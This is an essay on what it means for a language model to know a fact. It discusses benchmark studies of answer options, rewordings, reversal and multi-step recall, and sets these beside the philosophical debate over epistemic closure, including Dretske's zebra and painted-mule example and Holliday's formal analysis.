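*None of the Others* (2025) proposed replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", so that a model can't succeed just by associating the question with a familiar answer. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) made this change to 100 medical questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that "none" was now correct. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 93 to 84 per cent, o3-mini's from 96 to 79, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81 to 43.

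Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should keep its score because the medical reasoning hasn't changed, but the altered question sets a different task. A model originally only had to find one option better than the others, and now it has to be confident enough to reject a treatment that might be a reasonable second choice. *None of the Others* also points out that "none" is seldom the right answer in ordinary tests, so a model may have learned to avoid it. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the models lacked the medical knowledge.

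Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, used a better control. They removed the right option from 1,118 maths questions, allowed models to decline to answer, and separately analysed the questions each model had always answered correctly in the original format. Even on those, when told to decline if no option was valid, GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10.2 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4 per cent. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 9.1 per cent of the time with these instructions, but 31.2 per cent when the instructions mentioned only the penalty for a wrong answer. So more than two-thirds of its failures seem to have come from treating the list as if it had to contain the answer. The rest are better evidence that it could not reliably reject the wrong options.

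This weakness has shrunk. Across all the maths questions, GPT-4.1-mini picked a wrong option 31 per cent of the time, and its successor, GPT-5-mini, 14.4 per cent. But on a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini still picked one for 42 per cent of the questions it had consistently answered correctly. Maths may be easier because a model can calculate a result and see that it isn't listed.

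A model could also do well on such tests by choosing "none" whenever it is confused. To check this, *DialToM* (2026), which tests predictions about how conversations will continue, added "none of the above" to questions that had a right option. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly chose "none" at most 4 per cent of the time. When "none" was correct, the model chose it 93 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the type of conversation, compared with 53 to 76 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the newer model rarely chose "none" wrongly, its improvement is mostly real.

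### Telling near-twins apart

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested models on pairs of easily confused scientists. Each of their 2,925 descriptions fits both scientists except for one decisive fact, and the model has to choose between the two names without searching the web. One illustration describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi.

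Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong scientist only 2.5 per cent of the time when it reasoned briefly, but it may have had an advantage because Gemini helped write the questions. DeepSeek V3.2 was wrong 37.2 per cent of the time without reasoning and 10.6 per cent with it. More reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9 to 6.2 per cent. GPT-5.2 hardly benefited and was still wrong about one time in ten.

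The experiment included two controls that most of the others lack. When Hu and colleagues supplied profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors, and the worst was wrong 3.4 per cent of the time. The models therefore understood the task and could compare two people. Hu and colleagues also asked about each of the decisive facts separately. With little reasoning, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76 per cent of the pairs, yet it chose the wrong scientist in 19 per cent of those cases. Lucky guesses on the separate questions may account for some of these errors but probably not all of them, so Claude seems to have had information that it did not use.

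The model may then know what each scientist did without knowing which of them fits the description. A test of the separate facts would provide evidence of the first kind of knowledge but little evidence about the second.

### Changing the wording

Users don't all phrase a question the way the tester did. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 1,500 problems, using language models to produce and check about 20 rewordings of each. Phi-4, a small model from 2024, solved 93.4 per cent of the school maths problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2 per cent in at least one wording but only 38.2 per cent in every wording.

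The last figure is less alarming than it looks. If a model had a 95 per cent chance of being right on each wording, and its errors were independent, it would get 20 wordings in a row right only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Real errors aren't independent, but succeeding on every wording still gets harder as wordings are added. Some of the rewordings also removed content or added ambiguity, and Thakur and colleagues did not compare the automatic checks with human judgement, so a few of the "failures" may have been sensible responses to a worse question.

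In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people check a sample of about 1,250 reworded questions. The checkers agreed that 92 to 98 per cent asked exactly the same thing as the original, depending on the set of questions. Rewording typically changed the average accuracy of the 13 models, which included GPT-4.1 and several Qwen 3 models, by no more than 5 points. But for up to 23 per cent of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across the wordings. A model's average accuracy can therefore stay stable even when many of the individual verdicts change, so the average doesn't settle whether the model knows a particular fact.

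Grading can also make a model look unstable. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the models' apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from rigid scoring methods, which missed correct answers in unexpected words. They concluded that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed. A tester should grade answers by their meaning, and should also repeat the same prompt to see how often the answer varies anyway.

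### What an evaluator has to state

"The model knows that the garden is in Okayama" is hard to check because it doesn't specify what would count as failing. An evaluator can make it checkable by stating the alternatives, the range of prompts and the error rate allowed. For example:

*Without searching the web or seeing a list of options, model B correctly says whether the Ikeda garden and the Mito garden are in Okayama or Tokyo, in response to any ordinary English question that names the lords, and is wrong no more than 5 per cent of the time about either garden.*

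The teacher and the travel agent could both check this, even if they disagree about whether it is enough for knowledge. A contextualist would expect them to disagree when they need the model to rule out different things.

The alternatives in a test should include those the model is likely to confuse with the correct answer, and the evaluator should say whether the prompt lists them as options. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the model ruled out a wrong answer or the tester excluded it.

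When evaluators define the range of prompts, they should specify the model's settings as well as the wording, since reasoning made a large difference in the experiment with the scientists. They should also specify whether misleading questions count. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested scored 88 to 96 per cent on well-formed questions about the news, but 19 to 70 per cent when a question contained a subtle false assumption. A similar question about the garden would be "In which part of Tokyo did the Ikeda lords build Koraku-en?" A model that named a district would be making a serious mistake, but an evaluator who had promised only correct answers to well-formed questions would still be right.

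One correct answer is very little evidence that a model is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. A tester would need about 59 correct answers to randomly chosen prompts, with no errors, to support that claim with the usual 95 per cent confidence, because a model that was wrong exactly 5 per cent of the time would have just under a 5 per cent chance of getting all 59 right. The tester also has to say whether declining to answer counts as an error.

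The limit on errors should apply to each alternative separately. At the tourist office in Okayama, perhaps one visitor in fifty asks about the Mito garden. Model A could give all of those visitors a wrong answer and still have an overall error rate of only 2 per cent.

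## The closure principle and the case against it

Suppose an evaluator tests model B thoroughly and concludes that the model knows the Ikeda garden is in Okayama. If the garden is there, the texts that place it there are not all wrong. A model working from its weights alone could not detect such a shared error. Yet if the evaluator is right, the closure principle implies that model B knows there is no shared error, provided it infers this from the garden's location. In *The Case against Closure*, Dretske (2014) argues that the principle is false, as Robert Nozick did in 1981. Most epistemologists think it is true but disagree about how to treat the cases that led Dretske and Nozick to reject it.

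### Versions of the principle

On the simplest version of the closure principle, S knows q if S knows p and p entails q. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* explains that this is too strong, because every claim entails every theorem of logic, including complicated ones that S has never considered.

Adding that S must know that p entails q helps, but it isn't enough. A woman may know that she has ten fingers, and that if she has ten then the number of her fingers is not prime, without drawing the conclusion. She doesn't know the conclusion if she doesn't believe it, or if she believes it for a bad reason, such as an astrologer's word.

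Hawthorne, who replied to Dretske in *The Case for Closure*, therefore prefers a version based on deduction. If S knows p, comes to believe q by competently deducing it from p, and still knows p throughout, then S knows q. The last condition excludes cases where S stops knowing p because S comes across evidence against it during the deduction.

Alspector-Kelly, a critic of closure, points out a remaining gap, which is that a deduction takes time, and S might lose track of why q follows and end up believing it out of wishful thinking. In his version, which the rest of this section uses, anyone who at a given moment knows p, and believes q because p entails it, knows q at that moment. S may also have other reasons for believing q. Someone who counts twelve people at a meeting and infers that the required ten are present may already have been told so by phone.

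The principle doesn't specify how S knows q. A later section covers transmission, the stronger claim that S can come to know q through the inference. Critics of closure accept that most deductions from known claims lead to more knowledge, but deny that all do.

### Why closure seems undeniable

If someone knows p and sees that q must be true if p is, it is hard to understand how they could fail to know q. The philosopher Richard Feldman called the denial of closure "one of the least plausible ideas" in recent epistemology. Hawthorne compares closure to the principle that if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cem, then Ann is taller than Cem. He admits that closure is a little less obvious, since a paper arguing against the height principle would be ridiculous, unlike one arguing against closure.

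Sceptics use closure to argue that people know almost nothing:

1. You don't know that you aren't a handless brain in a vat, which a machine is stimulating to give you exactly the experiences you are having.
2. If you know that you have hands, you also know that you aren't a handless brain in a vat.
3. So you don't know that you have hands.

Closure supports the sceptic's second step, and the same argument can be used against nearly any claim about the outside world. G. E. Moore reasoned in the other direction: you know that you have hands, so you know that you aren't a handless brain in a vat. Closure doesn't favour either argument. It rules out only the case where you know that you have hands, infer from this that you aren't a handless brain in a vat, and still don't know that you aren't one. Someone who rejects closure can agree with the sceptic that you don't know you aren't a handless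 brain in a vat, and still say that you know you have hands.

For a language model, an error shared across the texts plays much the same role as the vat, because the texts are the model's only connection to the garden.

Dretske asks why knowledge should be closed when other attitudes aren't. For example, Tom regrets drinking three martinis last night. He knows this entails that he drank something, but he doesn't regret drinking something. The comparison proves little by itself, because deduction seems to be a way of acquiring knowledge, while nobody thinks it is a way of acquiring regrets.

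### The zebra and the painted mule

Dretske's best-known example, from 1970, is about a zoo visitor who sees a zebra in the zebra enclosure. Most people would say she knows it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it isn't a mule painted to look like one. But she hasn't washed the animal or tested its DNA, and a well-painted mule would look the same to her. Dretske thought she obviously doesn't know that it isn't a painted mule.

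Nozick held that a person knows something only if she would not believe it on the same basis if it were false. This sensitivity condition explains how she could know a premise but not the conclusion that follows from it.

- **"It is a zebra."** Imagine that this is false but that everything else is as much like the actual situation as possible. The zoo would be keeping some other animal there, perhaps a rhinoceros. It would look like a rhinoceros, and she wouldn't believe that it was a zebra. Her belief is sensitive.
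- **"It is not a painted mule."** This is false only if the animal is a painted mule, so that is the situation we have to imagine, however far-fetched it is. The animal would look like a zebra. She would believe that it was one and infer, just as she actually does, that it wasn't a painted mule. Her belief is insensitive.

If knowledge requires sensitivity, she doesn't know the conclusion, because it can be false in only one way and she would not notice if it were. She can still know the premise that the animal is a zebra, because an animal can fail to be a zebra in many ways and she would notice the most likely ones. If she also meets the other conditions for knowledge, she knows the premise but not the conclusion, so closure fails.

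Dretske applied a similar test to reasons. A person's reason for believing p is "conclusive" if they would not have it unless p were true. The animal's look is a conclusive reason for believing it is a zebra but not for believing it isn't a painted mule.

Dretske also argued that no source of information covers everything that follows from what it indicates. If a meter's pointer is at 5, it indicates that the quantity is 5. It follows that the meter isn't showing 5 when the quantity is really 2, but nobody could discover this by looking at the pointer. People can also remember what they had for breakfast without remembering that the past is real. Dretske called such consequences "heavyweight". He thought that if we had to know them to know anything else, we would know almost nothing.

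As Dretske accepted, this argument also needs the premise that some consequences of what we know can't be known in any way. A guest at a party can see that there is wine left in a bottle, but can't see that it isn't coloured water. She may still know it isn't because she tasted it earlier, and closure requires only that she know it somehow. Peter Klein argues that her reason can simply be that it follows from something else she knows. The premise is more plausible for the reality of the past than for the mule, since the zoo visitor presumably knows something about how reputable zoos behave.

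### Knowing that it is a zebra but not that it isn't a mule

Anyone who rejects closure has to accept that a sentence like "I know it's a zebra, but I don't know that it isn't a painted mule" can be true. Keith DeRose called such sentences "abominable conjunctions".

Dretske replies that abominable conjunctions are odd to say but can still be true, like "The refrigerator is empty but has lots of things in it". An empty refrigerator is full of gas molecules, which people don't normally count. Hawthorne answers that the oddness isn't limited to speech. When he thinks that someone has deduced q from something she knows, he believes that she knows q, rather than merely avoiding saying that she doesn't. Besson's *Abominable Conjunctions and Gricean Conversation* examines Dretske's explanation against Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as "be relevant" and "be truthful", and also concludes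 that the problem isn't only about conversation.

Alspector-Kelly has a different explanation. Nobody can sensibly say "It isn't a painted mule, but I don't know that it isn't". The visitor realises that she can't know the animal is a zebra if it is a painted mule. So if she claims to know it is a zebra, she has to take a view on whether it is a painted mule, and she has no view that she can sensibly state. This problem arises when people talk about their own knowledge, so it should disappear when they talk about someone else's. In his example, he and his wife read on a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While she is buying coffee, he asks the ticket agent whether the timetable has changed and learns that it hasn't. He would say that his wife knows when the train leaves, but not that she knows the timetable hasn't changed, because she didn't check.

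The example is persuasive, but a supporter of closure can reply that people usually have some reason to think a posted timetable is current, so his wife may also have known that it was. If Alspector-Kelly is right, an evaluator who has checked the texts about the garden can similarly say that model B knows where the garden is but doesn't know that the texts are free of a shared error.

Ordinary speakers often make judgements of this kind about other people. In *Epistemic Closure in Folk Epistemology*, Beebe and Monaghan repeated an experiment by John Turri in which Mr Maxwell parks his car in space C8 in the morning. At lunchtime his assistant mentions that thieves steal cars and asks whether his is still there. Maxwell either looks out of the window or just thinks, then answers that his car is in C8, so nobody has stolen it. The 120 participants rated two claims about what he knows on a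 scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

When Maxwell only thought about it, participants' average rating was 6.20 for the claim that he knows his car is in C8, but 3.75 for the claim that he knows it hasn't been stolen, and 53.3 per cent gave answers that conflicted with closure. When he looked, the averages were 6.45 and 5.62, and 81.7 per cent gave answers that fitted closure.

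Beebe and Monaghan suspected that participants thought Maxwell could see, without inferring it, that nobody had stolen the car. In another version, wizards sometimes destroy objects and replace them with exact replicas, so Maxwell couldn't tell by looking whether this had happened to the car. The averages for the two claims were close, at 4.28 and 4.08 when he looked and 4.58 and 4.50 when he didn't. About three-quarters of the answers were consistent with closure when he looked, and two-thirds when he didn't. In a third experiment, 208 professional mathematicians violated closure less often than 254 undergraduates did. Beebe and Monaghan conclude that closure is part of how people ordinarily think about knowledge, and that violations are slips by people with little practice in deduction.

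There are other explanations. Participants who denied that Maxwell knew either claim counted as following closure, and the mathematicians were more willing than the students to deny knowledge when he hadn't looked. The wizards may also have lowered both ratings by making a strange possibility hard to ignore, as contextualists would expect. The results from the original story still suggest that many people don't find it abominable to say that someone else knows p but not q.

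### Kripke's red barn

Saul Kripke objected that sensitivity makes closure fail in cases where nobody wants it to fail. He changed the story of Henry and the papier-mâché barns so that none of the copies are red. Henry sees a real red barn and infers that it is a barn. If it weren't a red barn, it wouldn't look like one, so his belief that it is a red barn is sensitive. But if it weren't a barn, it would be a copy in another colour, and he would still believe it was a barn. The simple sensitivity condition therefore implies that Henry can know that he sees a red barn but not that he sees a barn.

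Dretske replies that his own theory avoids this because it applies the test to Henry's reason. If Henry believes he is looking at a barn because it looks like a red barn, he knows it is a barn, since he would not have had that reason unless it was one. He doesn't know this if the colour makes no difference to his belief. Goldman's case of the dachshund and the wolf works the same way.

Alspector-Kelly thinks this reply saves closure by giving the wrong verdict. Henry has no idea that all the red barns are real. If he didn't know in Goldman's original story that he saw a barn, it is strange for him to know it now because of a fact about paint he has never heard of. This objection will not trouble people who think Henry knew all along.

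### How the failure spreads

Three rules that seem even more obvious than closure in general raise a harder problem. In each, S infers a conclusion from something S knows.

- **Addition:** if S knows p, S can know "p or q".
- **Simplification:** if S knows "p and q", S can know p.
- **Equivalence:** if S knows p, S can know any claim that is logically equivalent to p.

Let Z be "It is a zebra" and M be "It is a painted mule". Z entails not-M. Addition and Equivalence are then enough to derive the conclusion that Dretske and Nozick wanted to block:

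1. The visitor knows Z.
2. By Addition, she can know "Z or not-M".
3. "Z or not-M" is equivalent to not-M. If not-M is true, then so is "Z or not-M". Conversely, if "Z or not-M" is true, then either not-M is true or Z is, and Z entails not-M.
4. By Equivalence, she can know not-M.

Simplification leads to the same conclusion. Z entails not-M, so Z is equivalent to "Z and not-M". She can therefore know "Z and not-M" by Equivalence, and not-M by Simplification.

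Two equivalent claims are false in exactly the same situations, so sensitivity can't fail for only one of them. Dretske and Nozick therefore accepted Equivalence. Dretske also accepted Simplification and Addition, while Nozick accepted Addition but rejected Simplification. Alspector-Kelly points out that both positions are therefore inconsistent as stated. To be consistent, Dretske and Nozick would have to give up either Equivalence or both of the other rules.

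A critic of closure can answer that the claim that the visitor can't learn not-M from Z by any route is also very intuitive, so we have to give up something intuitive either way. But without Simplification, someone could know that two things are both true and be unable to work out from this that one of them is. That is a lot to accept to avoid the conclusion that zoo visitors know they aren't looking at painted mules.

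### Hawthorne's reply to Dretske

Hawthorne uses the argument from Simplification, which he calls Distribution, against Dretske. He describes the result as a significant problem for Dretske's view, but not a decisive refutation. He then argues from the rule, which many philosophers accept, that people should assert only what they know. If the visitor follows this rule and Dretske is right, she will assert that the animal is a zebra and that a zebra can't be a painted mule. But she will refuse to assert that the animal isn't a painted mule, without retracting either claim. Hawthorne compares her to Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion.

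He also argues that Dretske's test for conclusive reasons makes closure fail in the wrong cases. Suppose someone eats a little salmon, knows that she ate less than a pound, and infers that she ate less than 14 pounds. Suppose also that eating 14 pounds would make her hallucinate having eaten hardly any. Her experience is then a conclusive reason for believing that she ate less than a pound, but not for believing that she ate less than 14 pounds. On Dretske's theory she would know the first proposition but not the second, even though the second is not a heavyweight proposition.

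The test is too easy to pass in other cases. Someone with a headache has a conclusive reason to believe "I have a headache and I am not a brain in a vat". If this belief were false, it would be because the headache was absent, and then the person wouldn't have the reason.

Dretske wrote that his case against closure didn't depend on this theory of reasons. Without it, though, he needs another way to pick out the heavyweight consequences. Stephen Yablo has suggested that closure holds only when q introduces no subject matter that p lacks. Hawthorne doubts that any restriction can block the conclusion about the vat while allowing all the ordinary deductions.

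Hawthorne doesn't claim to have solved the puzzle that led Dretske to reject closure. Someone who reads in a reliable newspaper that Manchester United beat Coventry City seems to know the result. That result implies that the paper did not misprint a defeat as a win. It is odd to say either that the reader knew this before opening the paper or that the reader learned it by reading the paper.

### Keeping closure through safety

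Philosophers who require safety instead of sensitivity can say that the visitor knows both claims. Zoos don't paint mules, so her belief that the animal isn't a painted mule could not easily have been false.

But this belief is safe only because painted mules are so unlikely, and it would have been just as safe if she had got it from an astrologer. Supporters of safety can reply that knowledge has other requirements. Alspector-Kelly objects, however, that closure was appealing because deducing q from p ensures that one knows q, and here the deduction does nothing to make the belief in q safe.

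Safety gives a different result when thieves could easily have taken Maxwell's car. He could then easily have been wrong that nobody had stolen it, and also wrong that it was in C8, so he knows neither claim and closure holds. But if the local thieves dislike that model, he may know both, so whether he knows where his car is depends on the thieves' preferences.

Safety also seems to allow failures of closure. Suppose you are watching your car on a closed-circuit monitor, and you infer that nobody has stolen it. The monitor is reliable when it works, but it could easily have gone blank. You would then have phoned a friend, who would have told you that the car was in its space while he was driving away in it, and you would have believed him and made the same inference. Your actual belief that the car is in its space is safe, because you base it on the monitor. But you infer from this that nobody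 has stolen the car, and that belief is unsafe because you could easily have made the same inference and been wrong.

Timothy Williamson answers that the basis of an inferred belief includes the basis of its premise. On this view, a belief inferred from what the monitor shows has a different basis from one inferred from what the friend says, so closure holds in this case. This way of counting bases is controversial, and the question of how to count them is another instance of the generality problem.

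### Keeping the alternatives fixed

Dretske thought the visitor can ignore painted mules when the claim is that the animal is a zebra, but not when the claim is that it isn't a painted mule. Stine objected that changing the relevant alternatives partway through an argument is a mistake "akin to equivocation". If they stay the same, the visitor knows neither claim when a painted mule is a relevant alternative, and both when it isn't.

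Stine thought that in normal circumstances she knows both that the animal is a zebra and that it isn't a painted mule, and that she needs no evidence for the second. Saying that she knows it sounds odd, because "S knows q" normally suggests that q might have been in doubt. But a statement can be true even when what it suggests is false. If a man who knows that his wife is in the kitchen says "She is in the kitchen or in the bedroom", his statement is true but misleading.

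Mark Heller defended Dretske against the charge of equivocation. Suppose it's true that if I had struck this match, it would have lit. It doesn't follow that it would have lit if I had soaked it and then struck it. This involves no equivocation, because we use a single ranking of possibilities from close to remote, and the mention of soaking makes us look further along it. Heller thinks the same happens with the possibility of a painted mule, which becomes relevant only because the claim is about painted mules. His defence shows that Dretske's view is coherent, but it doesn't make the resulting failures of closure any easier to accept.

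Most contextualists agree with Stine that closure holds within a single context. They add that considering painted mules tends to raise the standard for knowledge, which explains why the visitor then seems not to know that the animal isn't a painted mule. Dretske complained that this would make philosophers the most ignorant people in the world, since they think about such possibilities all day. Hawthorne points out that, for a contextualist, the evaluator's context sets the standard, so an evaluator who isn't worried about painted mules can truly say that a worried philosopher knows the animal is a zebra.

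The drawback of Stine's view is that it implies people know some things about the world even though they could not tell if those things were false. She was prepared to accept this. She also mentioned, but did not favour, counting the visitor's general knowledge of zoos as evidence.

### Which theories keep which principles

Holliday (2014), in *Epistemic Closure and Epistemic Logic I*, worked out exactly how much closure several of these theories preserve. In his example, a medical student correctly concludes that a patient has a common condition, c, after running laboratory tests to rule out another common condition with the same symptoms. A very rare disease, x, would have given the same test results as c. She knows nobody with x can have c, but she hasn't done the further tests that would detect x.

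If each claim has its own set of alternatives, she knows that the patient has c, because she has ruled out the most relevant way for that to be false. But she doesn't know that the patient doesn't have x, because that would be false if the patient had x, which she can't rule out. If all claims share one set of alternatives, and x is too rare to be in it, she knows both.

Holliday turned the theories into precise rules and applied them to an ideal reasoner, who believes everything that follows from her beliefs, so closure can't fail just because she overlooked a conclusion. He found that whether closure holds depends on whether a theory gives every claim the same set of relevant alternatives, and on whether it counts a situation as ruled out for all claims or only for a particular one.

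| Theory | Relevant alternatives | Ruling out | Full closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | same set for every claim | same for every claim | kept |
| Dretske, on Heller's picture | separate for each claim | same for every claim | lost |
| Sosa's safety | same set for every claim | depends on the claim | lost |
| Nozick, Heller | separate for each claim | depends on the claim | lost |

Theories that give up full closure give up nearly all of it. Leaving aside knowledge about one's own knowledge, they guarantee that someone who knows certain claims also knows a further claim only if it is a logical truth or is equivalent to one of the known claims or to several of them joined by "and". Simplification, the step from "p and q" to q, therefore fails. On these theories, the student knows that the patient has c and doesn't have x, but she doesn't know that the patient doesn't have x. Addition, the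 step from p to "p or q", also fails, even for someone who knows both p and q.

Holliday considers this strong evidence against these theories, even for readers who sympathise with Dretske. Some of the principles that survive are also nearly as useful to a sceptic as closure itself. For example, someone who knows p, and knows that if p then q, must still know "p and q". A sceptic can therefore argue that you don't know "I have hands and I'm not a brain in a vat", and conclude that you don't know you have hands.

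Safety loses closure in Holliday's analysis because S may believe a conclusion in a nearby situation without believing the premise that entails it. Suppose Henry sees a red barn but could easily have seen a white fake barn instead. He wouldn't have believed that the fake was a red barn, so that possibility doesn't make his belief that he sees a red barn unsafe. But he would have believed that it was a barn, so his belief that he sees a barn is unsafe. This result applies to a version of safety that ignores the basis on which S holds a belief. Holliday notes that a version that includes bases may preserve closure for conclusions that S actually deduces, although Alspector-Kelly's monitor case challenges that too.

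Lewis's theory keeps closure, but it allows the student to know that the patient doesn't have x without any test that could detect x. If knowledge required ruling out every possibility, closure would also hold, but hardly anyone would know anything.

### Two choices about the alternatives

The question of what determines the relevant alternatives is separate from the question of whether p and q have different ones. Dretske thought that the knower's circumstances determine them and that each claim has its own. Lewis thought that the evaluator's situation matters and that a single set applies to every claim in a given context. But other combinations are possible. On a safety theory, the knower's circumstances determine a single set of nearby situations. Alspector-Kelly describes Heller's contextualist theory, on which closure fails in ordinary contexts. He also argues that contextualists don't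 need closure to explain why abominable conjunctions sound wrong, because once someone is considering whether the animal is a mule, the claim to know that it is a zebra is false too. Someone can therefore accept that the evaluator's situation helps determine the alternatives and still reject closure.

Suppose the teacher whose quiz offers Okayama, Kyoto and Hiroshima says that model B knows where the garden is. If those cities are the only relevant alternatives for every claim, model B knows that the garden is in Okayama because it can rule out the other two. A shared error in the texts is then never a relevant alternative, so if model B infers that there is no such error, it knows that too. If the teacher instead chooses alternatives separately for each claim, a shared error is an obvious alternative to the claim that there is none. Model B would give the same answer if the texts did share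 an error, so it doesn't know that they don't.

Deducing a conclusion doesn't enable the model to detect anything it couldn't detect before. The dispute is about whether knowing q requires the ability to distinguish q from far-fetched ways it could be false. Stine holds that it doesn't. If she is right, a traveller who hears that model B knows there is no shared error has learned that the evaluator is setting that possibility aside, but not that anyone has checked the texts.

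## Whether models accept what follows from their own answers

Suppose a language model says that the Ikeda garden is in Okayama, then says yes when a user asks whether it is in Tokyo. The first answer entails that the garden isn't in Tokyo, so the model has failed to accept a consequence of its own answer. This is an error of inference, not a counterexample to closure. The closure principle applies only to someone who knows p and believes q because p entails it, and this model doesn't believe q, which here is that the garden isn't in Tokyo.

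Dretske and Nozick described a different kind of failure. Model B might infer from the garden's location that the texts about it don't share an error, and print that conclusion whenever a user asks. Dretske and Nozick would say that the model still doesn't know the conclusion. Experiments can show whether models draw and accept the consequences of their answers, but they can't settle whether the two philosophers are right, because the model would print the same words whether or not it knew the conclusion.

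### Platypuses and eggs

Fierro and colleagues compared five definitions of knowledge and illustrated them with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers conflict, because if no mammal lays eggs, a platypus that lays eggs can't be a mammal.

The true-belief definition rules out any such conflict, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that Llama-3 doesn't know, by this definition, that platypuses are mammals. It does know this by the looser useful-prediction definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of most mammals.

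The model's answers may not conflict. People say that birds fly without denying that penguins exist, and the model's answer about mammals may be the same sort of generalisation. When the researchers asked Llama-3 to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, it said that they are, even though they lack some of the usual features. Asking "Does any mammal lay eggs?" would have been a better test.

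### Reversing a fact

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained versions of GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When given the description, the largest version produced the right name 96.7 per cent of the time, but when given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time. Descriptions are hard to reproduce word for word, but the model also failed when the answer was a name. For facts that the training sentences had stated with the name first, it never produced the name from the description, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

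The gap was smaller for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son.

The models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference. They struggled to recall a fact when asked about it in reverse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* supports this explanation for newer models. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts if the question followed the order of the source text, and 74 per cent if the question was reversed. Reasoning first cut the gap from 9 points to 2. When the 13 models in the study could choose from a list, reversed questions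 were no harder than direct ones. A model that picks the right name from a list accepts the reversed claim, even if it can't produce the name unaided.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reverse of a statement doesn't always follow from it. "The Ikeda garden is in Okayama" entails that Okayama has a garden the Ikeda lords built, but not that every garden in Okayama is theirs.

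### Changing a fact

When Meng and colleagues edited a model's stored facts, the changes usually carried over to paraphrases, but changing one fact should also change others that follow from it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this with about 4,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For instance, if an edit makes Jack Depp a son of Johnny Depp, the model should also call him a sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. They counted only edits that had worked and test questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

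The models' average accuracy after an edit ranged from 38 to 66 per cent, on tests that also checked whether other facts had stayed the same. On logical consequences alone, GPT-2 scored between 26.5 and 39.1 per cent, depending on the editing method. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights, worked better. *ChainEdit*, a 2025 paper on editing, still describes logical consequences as the hardest kind of ripple effect, which suggests that the problem outlasted those early models.

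Half of the edits installed falsehoods, which no model can know, so these tests measure inference rather than knowledge. In a sample of LLaMA's errors after edits to its weights, only about a fifth repeated the old answer. The rest were non-answers such as "unknown", wrong names or unrelated text.

### Combining several facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, pairs of invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models recalled the individual facts well, but did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born. Most of their answers were right when they could write out the steps first.

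One possible explanation is that a network runs through its layers in a fixed order. To answer in one pass, it has to identify Hay in an early layer and look up his birthplace in a later one. If the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer, the network has already passed it by the time it identifies Hay. Writing "Hay" lets the network start again from the first layer with the name as part of its input. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models still failed when the researchers forced the facts into the right order.

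The same models could answer immediately when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt, or when one was a real fact from their original training. Tests with isolated, invented facts may therefore understate what models can do, and tests about famous people may overstate it because the training text may already contain the combined answer.

A model may also fail because it is unreliable on the separate facts. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, controlled for this with questions about dates, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. They counted a question only if the model gave the right date in every paraphrase and answered each part correctly on its own. On questions that needed two facts, Qwen3-8B never failed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12 per cent of the time and DeepHermes-3 failed 47 per cent, although all three were about equally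 reliable on single facts. These figures rest on only 17 to 25 questions per model. With six facts, every model failed at least two-thirds of the time. Having the models write out their reasoning cut failures to between a fifth and a third of their previous level.

Small models can struggle even when the question contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion weights on a question of seven short sentences, which gave three birth years and specified who was born in the same year as whom. When the models answered without writing out steps, none reliably beat a random guess among the three years.

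Leading models that write out their reasoning are now far better at reasoning from premises they are given. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that one got a perfect score on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Reasoning from remembered facts has improved too. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then trained it to search its memory in writing before answering. For some questions it had to combine two facts, for example to infer "dogs are warm-blooded" from "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". On these it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt.

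Pure reversals remained hard. The model could suggest candidates and check each one in the original direction, but its checks were unreliable.

### Keeping a set of answers consistent

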